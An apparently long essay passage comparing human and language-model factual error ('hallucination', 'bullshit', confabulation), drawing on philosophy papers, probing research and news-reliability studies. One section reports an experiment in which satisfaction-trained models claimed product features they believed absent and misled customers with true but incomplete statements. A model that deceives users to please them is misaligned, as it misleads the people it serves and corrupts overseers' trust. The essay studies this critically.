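A rock is also indifferent to truth, in that it doesn't care about anything. Hicks and colleagues answer that rocks, unlike models, don't produce text that looks like a reply to a question. Fisher thinks producing such text isn't enough, because saying something normally requires intentions. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" haven't greeted anyone. If a model has no intentions, it hasn't said anything either, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

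Routledge (*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, 2025) objects that bullshit requires an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a play doesn't care whether the lines are true, but nobody calls that bullshit. According to Routledge, chatbots have no such motive either, although they may reflect their owners' political influence.

These replies succeed as objections to the word, but neither they nor the original argument settles whether people and models produce factual claims in the same way. If the original argument's main premise is that a model can't care about anything, no experiment could count for or against it, and it fails the first of the five tests.

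Fisher defines bullshitting in a way that experiments can address. A system bullshits if it answers a factual question with factual content without first assessing whether that content is true. Fisher concludes that models can bullshit in this sense but don't have to. In October 2023, when asked about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, ChatGPT told a cheerful story about photographers and a soaked but smiling Major. In November, given exactly the same prompt, it said there was no record of such an incident. This example is only one question asked twice, and Fisher doesn't know what changed in between.

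This definition is too broad because it covers a lot of ordinary human speech. Maria checked "1932" against her grandmother's story before she said it, but she would say "Canberra" when it came to mind, without checking it.

### A compass and a plate of sardines

Others reply that models are not indifferent to truth. Routledge compares a model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How reliably the most probable word makes a sentence true depends on the training text and later training.

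According to *Output first* (Wyatt, 2026), the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan argue that developers train some models specifically to give correct answers, and that those models seem to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. They also think it odd to call everything a model writes bullshit. People will use the word when a chatbot lists five articles that don't exist, but not when it finds real flaws in the draft of a paper.

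They therefore want to judge the output, whatever process produced it. Wyatt develops this idea by defining an assertion as bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. In an example Wyatt borrows from the philosopher Florian Cova, a tourist in Nice asks a waiter what a dish is. The waiter calls it "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the tourist gets sardines in oil. The name isn't exactly false, and an experienced diner might work out what it means, but it doesn't help the tourist decide what to order.

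Wyatt's definition explains why the invented articles annoy people, but it is less useful for comparing speakers because it leaves out how they arrived at their answers. If a careful historian gives the wrong year after a week in the archives, the answer may not further the inquiry, and then it counts as bullshit. A model's guess at a birthday doesn't count as bullshit if it happens to be right, because it furthers the inquiry.

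The compass tracks north without trying to. If someone puts a magnet beside it, it points the wrong way, and nothing in it detects the error. A language model could similarly be accurate without aiming at the truth.

### Should people use any of these words?

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucinate", "confabulate" and "bullshit". They treat all three as metaphors, which are meant to explain something unfamiliar by comparing it to something better understood. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can say which of their parts correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is unclear.

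They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are, but agree that they are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Hallucinating is also a kind of perceiving, while a chatbot makes its mistake when producing language, which is closer to an action.

"Confabulation" has several meanings. If it means seeming to remember an event from one's own life that never happened, a chatbot can't do it, because it has no personal past. Pantsar and Fabry add that people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and their experiences. They see no evidence that chatbots confabulate for this reason.

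They object to soft bullshit because its definition assumes that the speaker has an agenda. They object to hard bullshit because Hicks and colleagues rely on the developers' intentions and on our being able to describe ChatGPT as if it had intentions. They say neither shows that ChatGPT has intentions of its own.

Pantsar and Fabry prefer to call language models' mistakes "wrong" or "inaccurate". That is good advice for a newspaper, and they are right to reject "hallucination". Their case against "confabulation" is weaker because it concentrates on memories of one's own life. Confabulating patients were also unusually bad at rejecting false general knowledge, and Bernecker's definition covers remembered facts as well as experiences. "Wrong" and "inaccurate" also don't distinguish between errors with different causes. A model may have learned the wrong date from a joke website or guessed a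 birthday incorrectly, and people who want to prevent such errors need to know which happened.

### What aiming at truth would take

One way to make the question more precise is to separate two links: one between the evidence and what a speaker takes to be true, and one between what the speaker takes to be true and what they say. In an honest mistake, only the first link fails. The second fails when a liar says what they take to be false, or when a bullshitter speaks without regard to what they take to be true. A compass has no second link, because it has no belief about north that could differ from where it points.

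For a model, this requires an internal state that functions as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for such a state. Accuracy means that the state is usually right about facts such as when the bridge opened. Coherence means that it does not treat "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge did not open in 1932" as both true. Uniformity means that it works the same way for bridges as for birthdays, and use means that it affects what the model says. The paper draws on experiments that show the limits of relying on any single criterion.

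The usual way to look for such a state is to train a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity. Researchers take a large number of statements that they know to be true or false, run the model on each one, and record the vector at the last token. The probe then learns a weight for each number in the vector, so that it can estimate the probability that a statement is true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

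Here h is the model's vector, and w and b are what the probe learns. A real vector has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If w is (1.5, −1) and b is 0, a statement with the vector (2, 1) gets w·h = 2 and a probability of 0.88. A statement with the vector (−1, 0.5) gets −2 and a probability of 0.12. The researchers then test the probe on statements it wasn't trained on.

A probe can do well on such a test without detecting anything like a belief. Suppose the true statements were all like "Canberra is in Australia" and the false ones like "Canberra is in Peru". The probe may have learned only whether the two names often occur together. It would then fail on coherence, because it would classify "Canberra is not in Peru" as false. A probe that had learned what most people write could pass on coherence and still fail on accuracy, because it would classify popular misconceptions as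 true. Only a test that included misconceptions would reveal that failure.

Even a probe that handles all these statements shows only that the information is present. The model may not rely on it, as Millière and Buckner point out. To find out, researchers have to change the information and see what happens. In one study Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural from a model's internal activity, and the model became worse at choosing between "is" and "are". The equivalent for truth would be to push the vector along the probe's direction and see whether the model starts to reject a statement it had accepted.

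Kumaran and colleagues ran a similar experiment on confidence, which is close to a model's estimate that its answer is true. When they lowered this signal in Gemma 3 27B, the model declined far more questions. This is good evidence that the model uses the signal, at least for deciding whether to answer. The other criteria, accuracy, uniformity and coherence, look harder to meet. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "known answer" features respond to familiar names, so they are a poor guide to accuracy when the name is famous but the fact isn't. Qwen3-1.7B was cautious about recent events but almost never about obscure ones, so its caution wasn't uniform. And a model with the reversal curse, which can state a fact in only one direction, isn't very coherent.

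People don't meet these criteria perfectly either. Someone who knows that Noah built the Ark and still says that Moses took two of each animal has a belief that failed to affect the answer. People have beliefs despite such lapses, so a single lapse doesn't show that a speaker has none.

The evidence on confidence suggests that some models can distinguish likely truths from likely falsehoods, and that this affects their output. The remaining version of Marcus's claim, the one closest to Frankfurt's charge, is that the truth doesn't matter to models. How far that is true seems to depend heavily on training.

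### Training a model to please the customer

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on people's ratings makes language models indifferent to truth. Raters reward fluency, helpfulness and a pleasant tone. According to the paper, none of these is a measure of truth, so the training never pushes a model towards it.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested the effect of such training in a simulated shop. A model saw a table of product features, and a customer who could see only the prices asked about one of the features. The table listed the cheapest product as having that feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or had no entry for it. The researchers compared models before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

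| What the table showed | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Customers were much happier. More than 80% of the answers got the highest rating.

To find out whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it knew, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the features and used the probability of its answer as a measure of belief. They concluded that it still had much the same information but had become less committed to reporting it. They measured this with a "Bullshit Index":

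BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief in a statement and whether it says the statement is true. Suppose three speakers each give two statements a 90% chance of being true and two others a 10% chance.

| | The two likely statements | The two unlikely statements | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest speaker | Calls both true | Calls both false | 1 | 0 |
| Liar | Calls both false | Calls both true | −1 | 0 |
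| Bullshitter | Calls one true | Calls one true | 0 | 1 |

A liar and an honest speaker get the same score on the index, as Frankfurt would expect, because both take their own beliefs into account. Training raised the models' score by 0.285.

Indifference to truth may not explain all of that rise. A speaker whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and who calls a statement true whenever it seems more likely than not, would have an index of about 0.13, because the beliefs take many values and the claims only two. If the speaker instead called a statement true whenever it seemed at least 20% likely, the index would rise to about 0.31, although every claim would still depend on a belief. A lower threshold of this kind partly fits Liang and colleagues' results, since claims increased most where belief was low. It is a weaker explanation for why the model so often claimed a feature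 that the table plainly showed was missing.

After training, the truth still affected what the model claimed. It was about 30 percentage points more likely to claim a feature that the product had than one that it lacked. *The Polite Liar* also goes too far in saying that ratings can't encode truth, because a rater who knows the answer can rate a false answer lower. The customers in this shop couldn't see the features, so the experiment shows what happens when training rewards satisfaction and raters can't check the claims.

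Liang and colleagues also measured paltering, which means misleading people with literally true claims, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. After training, paltering was much more common, and each instance did nearly twice as much damage to customers' choices. A test that only counted false sentences would miss this harm.

Instructions mattered as well as training. When Liang and colleagues told several larger models to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, the models made more unsupported claims. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of answers with such claims rose by about 26 percentage points. Asking models to reason first did not solve the problem, and it led GPT-4o mini to produce more empty rhetoric and paltering.

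### Training a model to be right

Developers can also reward a model for answers that pass a check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Truth then affects training directly, and a pleasant tone does not raise the reward. This is probably what makes Gunkel and Coghlan's reply most convincing. A model trained this way can hardly be indifferent to truth in the way a model trained only to please might be, at least on the kinds of question it was checked on.

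It is less clear how far the effect carries over. In Michael and colleagues' tests, models trained to reason before answering matched their confidence to their accuracy much better than ordinary chat models did. But the models also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that checked answers caused the difference. Many everyday claims are also hard to check automatically. A program can check a bridge's opening date against an encyclopedia, but it has no source for checking what the crowd was singing. A check that rewards right answers without penalising wrong ones also still encourages guessing.

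The argument from indifference therefore looks weak on the fourth test. The same model became much more or less likely to report what it had been told, depending on what its developers rewarded, so the indifference can't result simply from being a language model.

### People who aren't trying to be right

The argument also has to pass the second test, and Frankfurt's account makes that harder because he was writing about people. His bullshitters include advertisers, who may not expect anyone to believe that smokers are as brave as cowboys. Wyatt adds people who write insincere statements because a job application requires one, and people who speculate about things they know almost nothing about. Frankfurt also thought that people who merely repeat bullshit are still producing it if whoever started it was unconcerned with the truth.

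Liang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by the psychologist Shane Littrell and two colleagues, which found that people who bullshitted more often also tended to be more receptive to several kinds of misleading information. If that is right, some people who bullshit may not be doing it cynically, because they are also careless about what they accept as true.

It is hard to say how much of ordinary conversation is like this, partly because people don't agree on what counts. When Liang and colleagues had people judge models' answers for empty rhetoric, paltering and similar faults, agreement between the judges was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge agreed with the majority verdict fairly well, but individuals agreed so little that the majority verdict may not mean much in doubtful cases.

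Someone who thinks people and models differ here can accept all this and still argue that a person who bullshits could have cared about the truth. The politician who flatters the town, for example, will want an accurate answer when he asks his doctor about a lump. Gunkel and Coghlan make a similar point when they object to calling models bullshitters. They argue that a human bullshitter is able to care about the truth but isn't doing so, while it is highly contentious whether a model is able to care about it at all.

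This is a better argument, because it is about a capacity and doesn't require people to be truthful all the time. Its weak point is the word "concern". If concern means letting what one takes to be true control what one says, some models have it to some extent. If it means wanting to be right, or minding when one is wrong, then the argument depends on whether models can want or mind anything, and behaviour may not reveal that. Anyone making the argument would also need to show that wanting to be right affects how people usually state facts, since people can say that Canberra is the capital of Australia without wanting anything very much.

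### Being held to a claim

People are accountable for what they assert. If Ben tells Maria that the museum is open on Mondays and she makes a wasted trip, she can complain to him, and he owes her at least an apology. A chatbot that tells her the same thing may well apologise too, but it is hard to see what it owes her.

Much of this is a matter of social status. If a railway company promises to refund anyone who misses a train because a clerk gave the wrong time, the company becomes accountable for what the clerk says, but the clerk still looks up trains in the same way. A law could likewise make a company answerable for its chatbot without changing the model's weights. A difference in status alone therefore doesn't pass the first test, because it isn't a difference in what either speaker can do.

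But holding people to account works only because they can respond to it. Someone about to testify under oath may search their memory harder, say "I think" more often, or refuse to guess. Afterwards, they can withdraw a claim that proves false and may be more careful next time. Researchers can test for these capacities, and models show some of them within a conversation. Models can withdraw a claim, and some can be instructed to decline questions they are likely to get wrong.

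The larger difference between people and language models is in what happens after a mistake. A person who confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital at a quiz night and gets laughed at will probably say Canberra the following week. A chatbot that makes the same mistake may accept the correction, but it is as likely as before to say Sydney to the next person who asks, unless it has saved a note or its developers use the correction in further training.

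## How do the strongest arguments on each side fare?

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for a fundamental difference, based on differences in memory, awareness of ignorance, contact with the world and concern for truth. It argues that a language model forms no beliefs and that its answers resemble human judgments only on the surface.

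Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, puts the idea more simply in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. He grants that people are often wrong too, but says the deeper problem is that a model can't detect its own errors, because it "cannot represent truth in the first place".

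### Seven stages of judgment

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors divide human judgment into seven stages and pair each with something a model does. They call the gap at each stage a fault line.

| Fault line | What people have | What models have, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception and a social situation | Text |
| Parsing | An organised picture of what is going on | Tokens |
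| Experience | Memories of events, intuitive physics and psychology, learned concepts | Statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | Calculation without aims |
| Causality | Causal models and "what if" reasoning | Correlations in text |
| Metacognition | A sense of how sure they are, and the ability to withhold judgment | Forced confidence |
| Value | Judgments that express what they care about and can cost them something | Probable next words |

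The paper's human and model stages don't correspond well. For the parsing stage, it compares a person's finished understanding of a scene with the way a model cuts text into tokens, which might split "therapist" into "the rapist". But tokenising is only the first step in processing a text, so a closer human counterpart would be light reaching the eye. In the Merkel example, the model's early layers then combined the parts of her name into one vector. The paper also pairs calculation in the layers with human emotion and goals, although those layers also recall facts and combine them.

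Some of the faults matter more than others for factual claims. The causality fault is mainly about reasoning. The grounding, motivation and value faults are about contact with events and concern for truth, and those differences depended heavily on a model's tools and training. The experience and metacognition faults bear most directly on how a model answers from its weights.

### A walk through words

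The paper supports its case by describing text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each token in the vocabulary is a point, and each line between points has a probability learned in training. The program follows one line at a time, and the path it takes is the answer. Paths tend to run through common phrases, so an answer may look like a conclusion when it is only where the path ended. On this view, nothing in the walk directs it towards true answers.

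The point about common phrases is sound. It fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 decoded likely sentences far more accurately than unlikely ones.

But the probabilities depend on the whole context, as the paper's own formula shows. "The capital of Australia is" and "The capital of France is" end in the same word, so if each step depended only on the current point, both would have the same probabilities for the next word. The picture therefore works only if each point is an entire context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible contexts of just ten tokens. Almost none of them has appeared in a text, so training can't have stored a separate probability for every line. The network has to compute the probabilities as it processes the text, and the picture leaves out how it does so.

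A pocket calculator that prints its answers one digit at a time also follows a path on a graph. Given "203 × 7 =", it assigns a probability of 1 to "1", then to "4", "2" and "1" in turn. Each step is right because the calculator multiplies. Inferring that a model can't evaluate anything because its output is such a path is therefore another case of the redescription fallacy.

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* (2026) that the label "next-token predictor" can't explain why GPT-2 wrote fluent but chaotic English while GPT-5 is a competent coding assistant, because the label fits both models. The description of a language model as a walk on a graph also fits both, so it can't explain the difference either.

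### Does anything separate true from false?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that language models have "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations" because they sample both from the same distribution. This is true of the sampling step, which uses only the probabilities. But it would support a fundamental difference only if the calculation that produces those probabilities also treated truths and falsehoods alike.

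An older experiment suggests that it doesn't. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked seven models from 2023 or earlier for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages. They put each question in 32 slightly different wordings and kept randomness as low as the software allowed. To measure consistency, they squared the share of answers that gave each date and added up the squares. If a model gave one date 24 times and another 8 times, its score would be

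(24/32)² + (8/32)² = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625

Consistency here is the chance that two answers picked at random agree. GPT-4 was right 54.4% of the time overall, but 90.8% of the time when it gave the same date for all 32 wordings of a question. Its true dates tended to change less with rewording than its false ones, so the calculations behind them must have differed in some way. But consistency doesn't guarantee truth. Falcon 7B, a much weaker model, gave perfectly consistent answers for 20 people and was right about one of them.

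Jacomy and Borra argue that people often know that they don't know something, while a model's ignorance is a complete "unknown unknown", hidden from the model itself. That would favour a fundamental difference. But their prompts were unfinished sentences such as "the precise date [name] was born is", which leave little room for "I don't know". They also compared the 32 answers themselves and gave the models no chance to do so.

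Kumaran and colleagues let models decline to answer, and some models used an internal confidence signal to decide whether to answer. That signal partly separates likely truths from likely falsehoods, so the claim that models don't separate them at all is too strong.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

According to the paper, scale "sharpens likelihood, not validity", meaning that larger models only estimate probabilities more finely. In slides for a 2026 conference held by GARR, the Italian research network, Quattrociocchi adds that training for benchmarks produces systems that do well on tests but "degrade under novelty".

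A hard test of that came in November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The theorem concerns the limits of efficient calculation, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

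No one had proved this theorem before, so the models can't have found a proof by choosing the most common version in their training text. A single invalid step can also ruin a proof. If a model gives valid steps a high probability in a new proof, its probabilities are tracking validity, so choosing likely steps is compatible with choosing valid ones in this case.

The proofs don't show that size alone made the difference. Developers also train models on answers that pass a check, and a model may discard many failed attempts before it finds a proof that works. Quattrociocchi and colleagues allow that external mechanisms can sometimes tie a model's output to the facts. But a proof checker only rejects bad proofs, so something else has to propose a good one, and random choices among plausible sentences would hardly ever do so. More importantly, a model can't work out an obscure birthday the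 way it can work out a proof. The proofs therefore count against the paper's general claims about evaluation, but they are little evidence of how models recall facts.

Someone could accept the proofs and still feel that something is missing. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Jessica Hullman (2026) discusses whether science aims at human insight or at a store of verified solutions. She describes a thought experiment in which the mathematician Terence Tao asks how comfortable people would be with an AI-designed cancer treatment that has a certificate of correctness and has passed a large trial, although no human understands how the AI found it. That is a good question about what people want from science, but it assumes the AI's answer is right, so it doesn't support the argument that a model can't separate true from false.

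### The memory fault

According to the paper, models have no episodic memory, "nothing like a lived past". If only a living creature can have a lived past, the claim is true by definition and fails the first of the five tests. A testable version is that people can recall when and where they learned something, but models can't.

People use that ability when they say that the café was closed yesterday, but seldom when they name a capital, so this version only partly passes the second test. On the third test, the paper doesn't compare people's and models' recall under matched conditions. This version also has trouble with the fourth test, because what models keep about the sources of facts depends largely on how developers train them. If every possible language model lacked episodic memory, the difference would be one of kind, but it would mainly affect claims about a speaker's own past.

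The paper also claims that models have learned clusters of words that occur together rather than concepts. The Dallas experiment counts against this view, because the model could use California features taken from one sentence to give the right capital in another. That is much of what one would expect a concept of California to do.

### The metacognition fault

The paper's claim about metacognition, that "humans can refrain from judging" while "LLMs must predict," is bolder and easier to test. It confuses producing a token with giving an answer. A model has to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know," just as a person can decline to judge by saying those words.

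People do withhold judgment in ordinary life, so the argument does fairly well on the first two tests. It fails the third and fourth because some models decline to answer questions when their confidence is low. The only claim still open is the narrower one that people have insight into their own particular knowledge and models don't.

The paper uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, and it says that this condition persists even when a model's outputs are accurate and calibrated. If so, nothing a model does could count against the claim. Yet the paper also recommends tests of when systems express uncertainty, ask for missing information or refuse to answer, and those tests are worth running only if models could pass them.

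One reply to the paper is that the differences are in how people and AI systems are calibrated. On this view, both have to act on uncertain evidence, and do so by comparing their confidence with a threshold. People get their calibration from the consequences of what they do, and models get theirs from statistical patterns. The reply also cites formal procedures by which AI systems suspend judgment, which the paper had called impossible.

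This reply counts against the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show that people and models are alike. A smoke alarm also compares uncertain evidence with a threshold and then acts. That description is as coarse as the walk on a graph, so it could also hide a difference in kind. If a separate program withholds a model's doubtful answers, that demonstrates an ability of the combined system and not necessarily of the model. The reply also includes the concession that people and models get their calibration from different sources, which is close to the critics' point that people are corrected by the world and models by text.

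*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts that the danger is real but attributes it instead to the separation of generated text from the practices by which people interpret and verify claims. This is a better diagnosis, because a newspaper that printed unchecked letters as news would create the same problem, however well the letter writers could think. But the diagnosis is about how people use models, so it provides little evidence about how a model arrives at a claim.

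There is evidence that using models this way affects people. TecnoAndroid's *Epistemia, dalla Treccani all'Europa* (2026) describes five experiments in which more than 3,000 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Some got an AI suggestion that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They said "I don't know" much less often than the others, made more mistakes and felt more confident. So people can withhold judgment, but they do it less when a plausible answer is available.

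### Judging the news

The same research group has compared people and models directly. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (PNAS, 2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues first gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked them to classify each outlet as reliable or unreliable. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites.

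The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well on the reliable ones, and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35% of them. The models were also more likely to reject a reliable outlet if it leaned right.

Next, the researchers gave the models only each outlet's web address. On the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could evidently do much of the task without reading the page. That doesn't prove they ignored the page when they had it. It also doesn't show that they differ from people, because nobody tested people on the addresses alone. Many people would call the BBC reliable without opening its website, because they know its reputation.

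Newer models show a similar pattern in medicine. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, GPT-5.2 classified cancer trials with 96% accuracy from the study's standard text and 82% from the title alone. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96% and 88%. The models were often correct without the full text, but they did use it when they had it. A title also describes its trial, so some correct answers may have come from reading the title carefully.

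In the direct comparison, 50 native Italian speakers without training in fact-checking chose five of six criteria for judging a news site and ranked them. Each person then looked at six Italian outlets, read up to two articles from each, and said whether each outlet was reliable. Programs running Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. The two groups had 27 outlets in common.

| | People | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
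|---|---|---|
| Agreement with NewsGuard | None to speak of | Caught every unreliable outlet, struggled with reliable ones |
| Top criterion | Factual accuracy | Factual accuracy |
| Who owns and funds the site | Often last | Among the top three |
| Tone and quality of writing | More important | Less important |

The model rejected 77% of the outlets that people had called reliable.

People and the model weighed the evidence differently, but these results don't favour people in the way the idea of epistemia suggests. Loru and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers look into who is behind a site, which is closer to the model's ranking, and that ordinary readers often take fluent writing as a sign of truth. If epistemia means letting plausible language replace checking, the people in this experiment seem to have been at least as prone to it as the model.

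People and models both ranked accuracy first, but Loru and colleagues explain that choice differently for each. In people it "likely reflects" deliberate reasoning, while in models it "appears" to rest on associations between words. Their evidence about the models is indirect, because much of it comes from keywords that the models gave to explain their verdicts, and a model's explanations don't always match how it reached its answer. Public summaries dropped these hedges. Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* states that models work by lexical associations and not critical reasoning. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi says that people considered external facts, past events and experience, but the PNAS experiment collected rankings, ratings and yes-or-no verdicts from people, and no written reasons.

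The conditions weren't well matched either. People's sessions lasted 15 to 20 minutes, so they had at most about three minutes per outlet. Judging a source also differs from stating a fact, though careful people do it when deciding what to state. The study is useful evidence that similar verdicts can rest on different criteria, but it doesn't show that only people evaluate.

### "Humans are imperfect reporters too"

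Defenders of models often answer such arguments by pointing to human failings. Hullman criticises one form of this reply in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense* (May 2026). In this form, defenders argue that if people can't report their own reasoning faithfully, a model's unfaithful reports are no reason to avoid applying words like "reasoning", "belief" and "understanding" to it.

Her first objection is logical: the defence treats two kinds of similar-looking report as indistinguishable because both are unreliable, without any solid reason to think that similar processes produce them. She is right. If two photographs are both blurred, that is no evidence that they show the same person. But the defence has a more modest use, which is to rebut one argument for a difference between models and people. If a critic argues that unfaithful reports prove that a model doesn't reason,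 human reports are a good counterexample.

Hullman's second objection is that the defence devalues inner experience. She argues that people have words such as "reasoning" because they notice in themselves the difference between thinking something through and, for example, making sensible remarks in a meeting on autopilot. In her view, the words get their meaning from that experience, and judging people and machines by their outputs leaves it out.

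One reader, Dale, replied that emotion and subjective experience may well be human but reasoning is something else, and that Hullman hadn't shown why the two must go together. Hullman answered that applying such words to AI is awkward because it separates things that have always come together in us, though she wasn't asking people to stop using them for machines. Another reader raised the harder problem that the experience might be a by-product of the process that generates what we say, with no influence on it.

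For factual claims, that last point matters most. The word-list experiments showed that a memory can feel genuine when it isn't, but Hart's results suggest that such feelings are still useful. A feeling like this may help determine whether Maria says "1932" or "I don't know", and researchers can look for something in a model that serves the same function, though finding it would not show whether the model feels anything.

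*The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) offers a stronger argument for sameness because it proposes a cause. People routinely treat their own conclusions as facts, and when they write, they rarely mark what they remember, what they have inferred and what they are guessing. Models trained on that writing learn to express all three in the same fluent tone.

If this is right, human habits explain some of the overconfidence of models. But it suggests that models are overconfident because they imitate people, and imitation can't fully explain why people are overconfident. The same behavior could therefore have different causes in models and people. One could test this explanation of models' overconfidence by training a model on text that labels each statement as remembered, inferred or guessed, and checking whether its confidence becomes more accurate.

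### Which errors, and why?

Long thinks the usual debate stops too early. He imagines a Sneerer, who says that models make things up and are confused about themselves, so they can't have minds like ours, and a Defender, who replies that people do all of that too. Long is writing mainly about consciousness, and he admits that he may have invented the people he is arguing with, but much of the dispute over factual claims takes the same form.

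He faults the Sneerer for treating errors as proof of incapacity, since people are often confused and are still intelligent. In his view, the Defender is wrong to stop at the fact that people and models both make errors, because people's inventions and inconsistencies follow different patterns from a model's and probably have different causes. He recommends the approach of cognitive psychologists, who learn how a system works by studying which errors it makes, in what pattern, and what that pattern implies about its capacities.

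This is good advice, though Long's own example shows that it is hard to follow. He says the reversal curse suggests that models store knowledge by a "pretty different mechanism" from people. But changes in training remove much of the curse, and it isn't known whether people store facts any differently. An error pattern narrows down the possible causes but doesn't always identify a single one, just as Ana and Ben could both write 23 for different reasons.

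Comparing patterns fairly can also be difficult. Jacomy and Borra asked models for the same birthday 32 times, starting afresh each time. A person would remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than their knowledge justified. Asking again weeks later would reduce this problem. Researchers would also need a pattern that distinguishes models from people. Across the models, answers were more consistent for more famous people, with a correlation of 0.72, but people presumably know famous birthdays better too.

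A more informative experiment would teach people and a model the same invented biographies, showing each one equally often, and then test both without the text. Some of the people could have similar names, and some facts could appear in only one order. If people and the model confused the same names and failed on the same questions that reversed the order, the Defender would have evidence of a shared cause. The Sneerer could begin to argue for a fundamental difference if people and the model made different errors, and continued to do so when the researchers changed the training.
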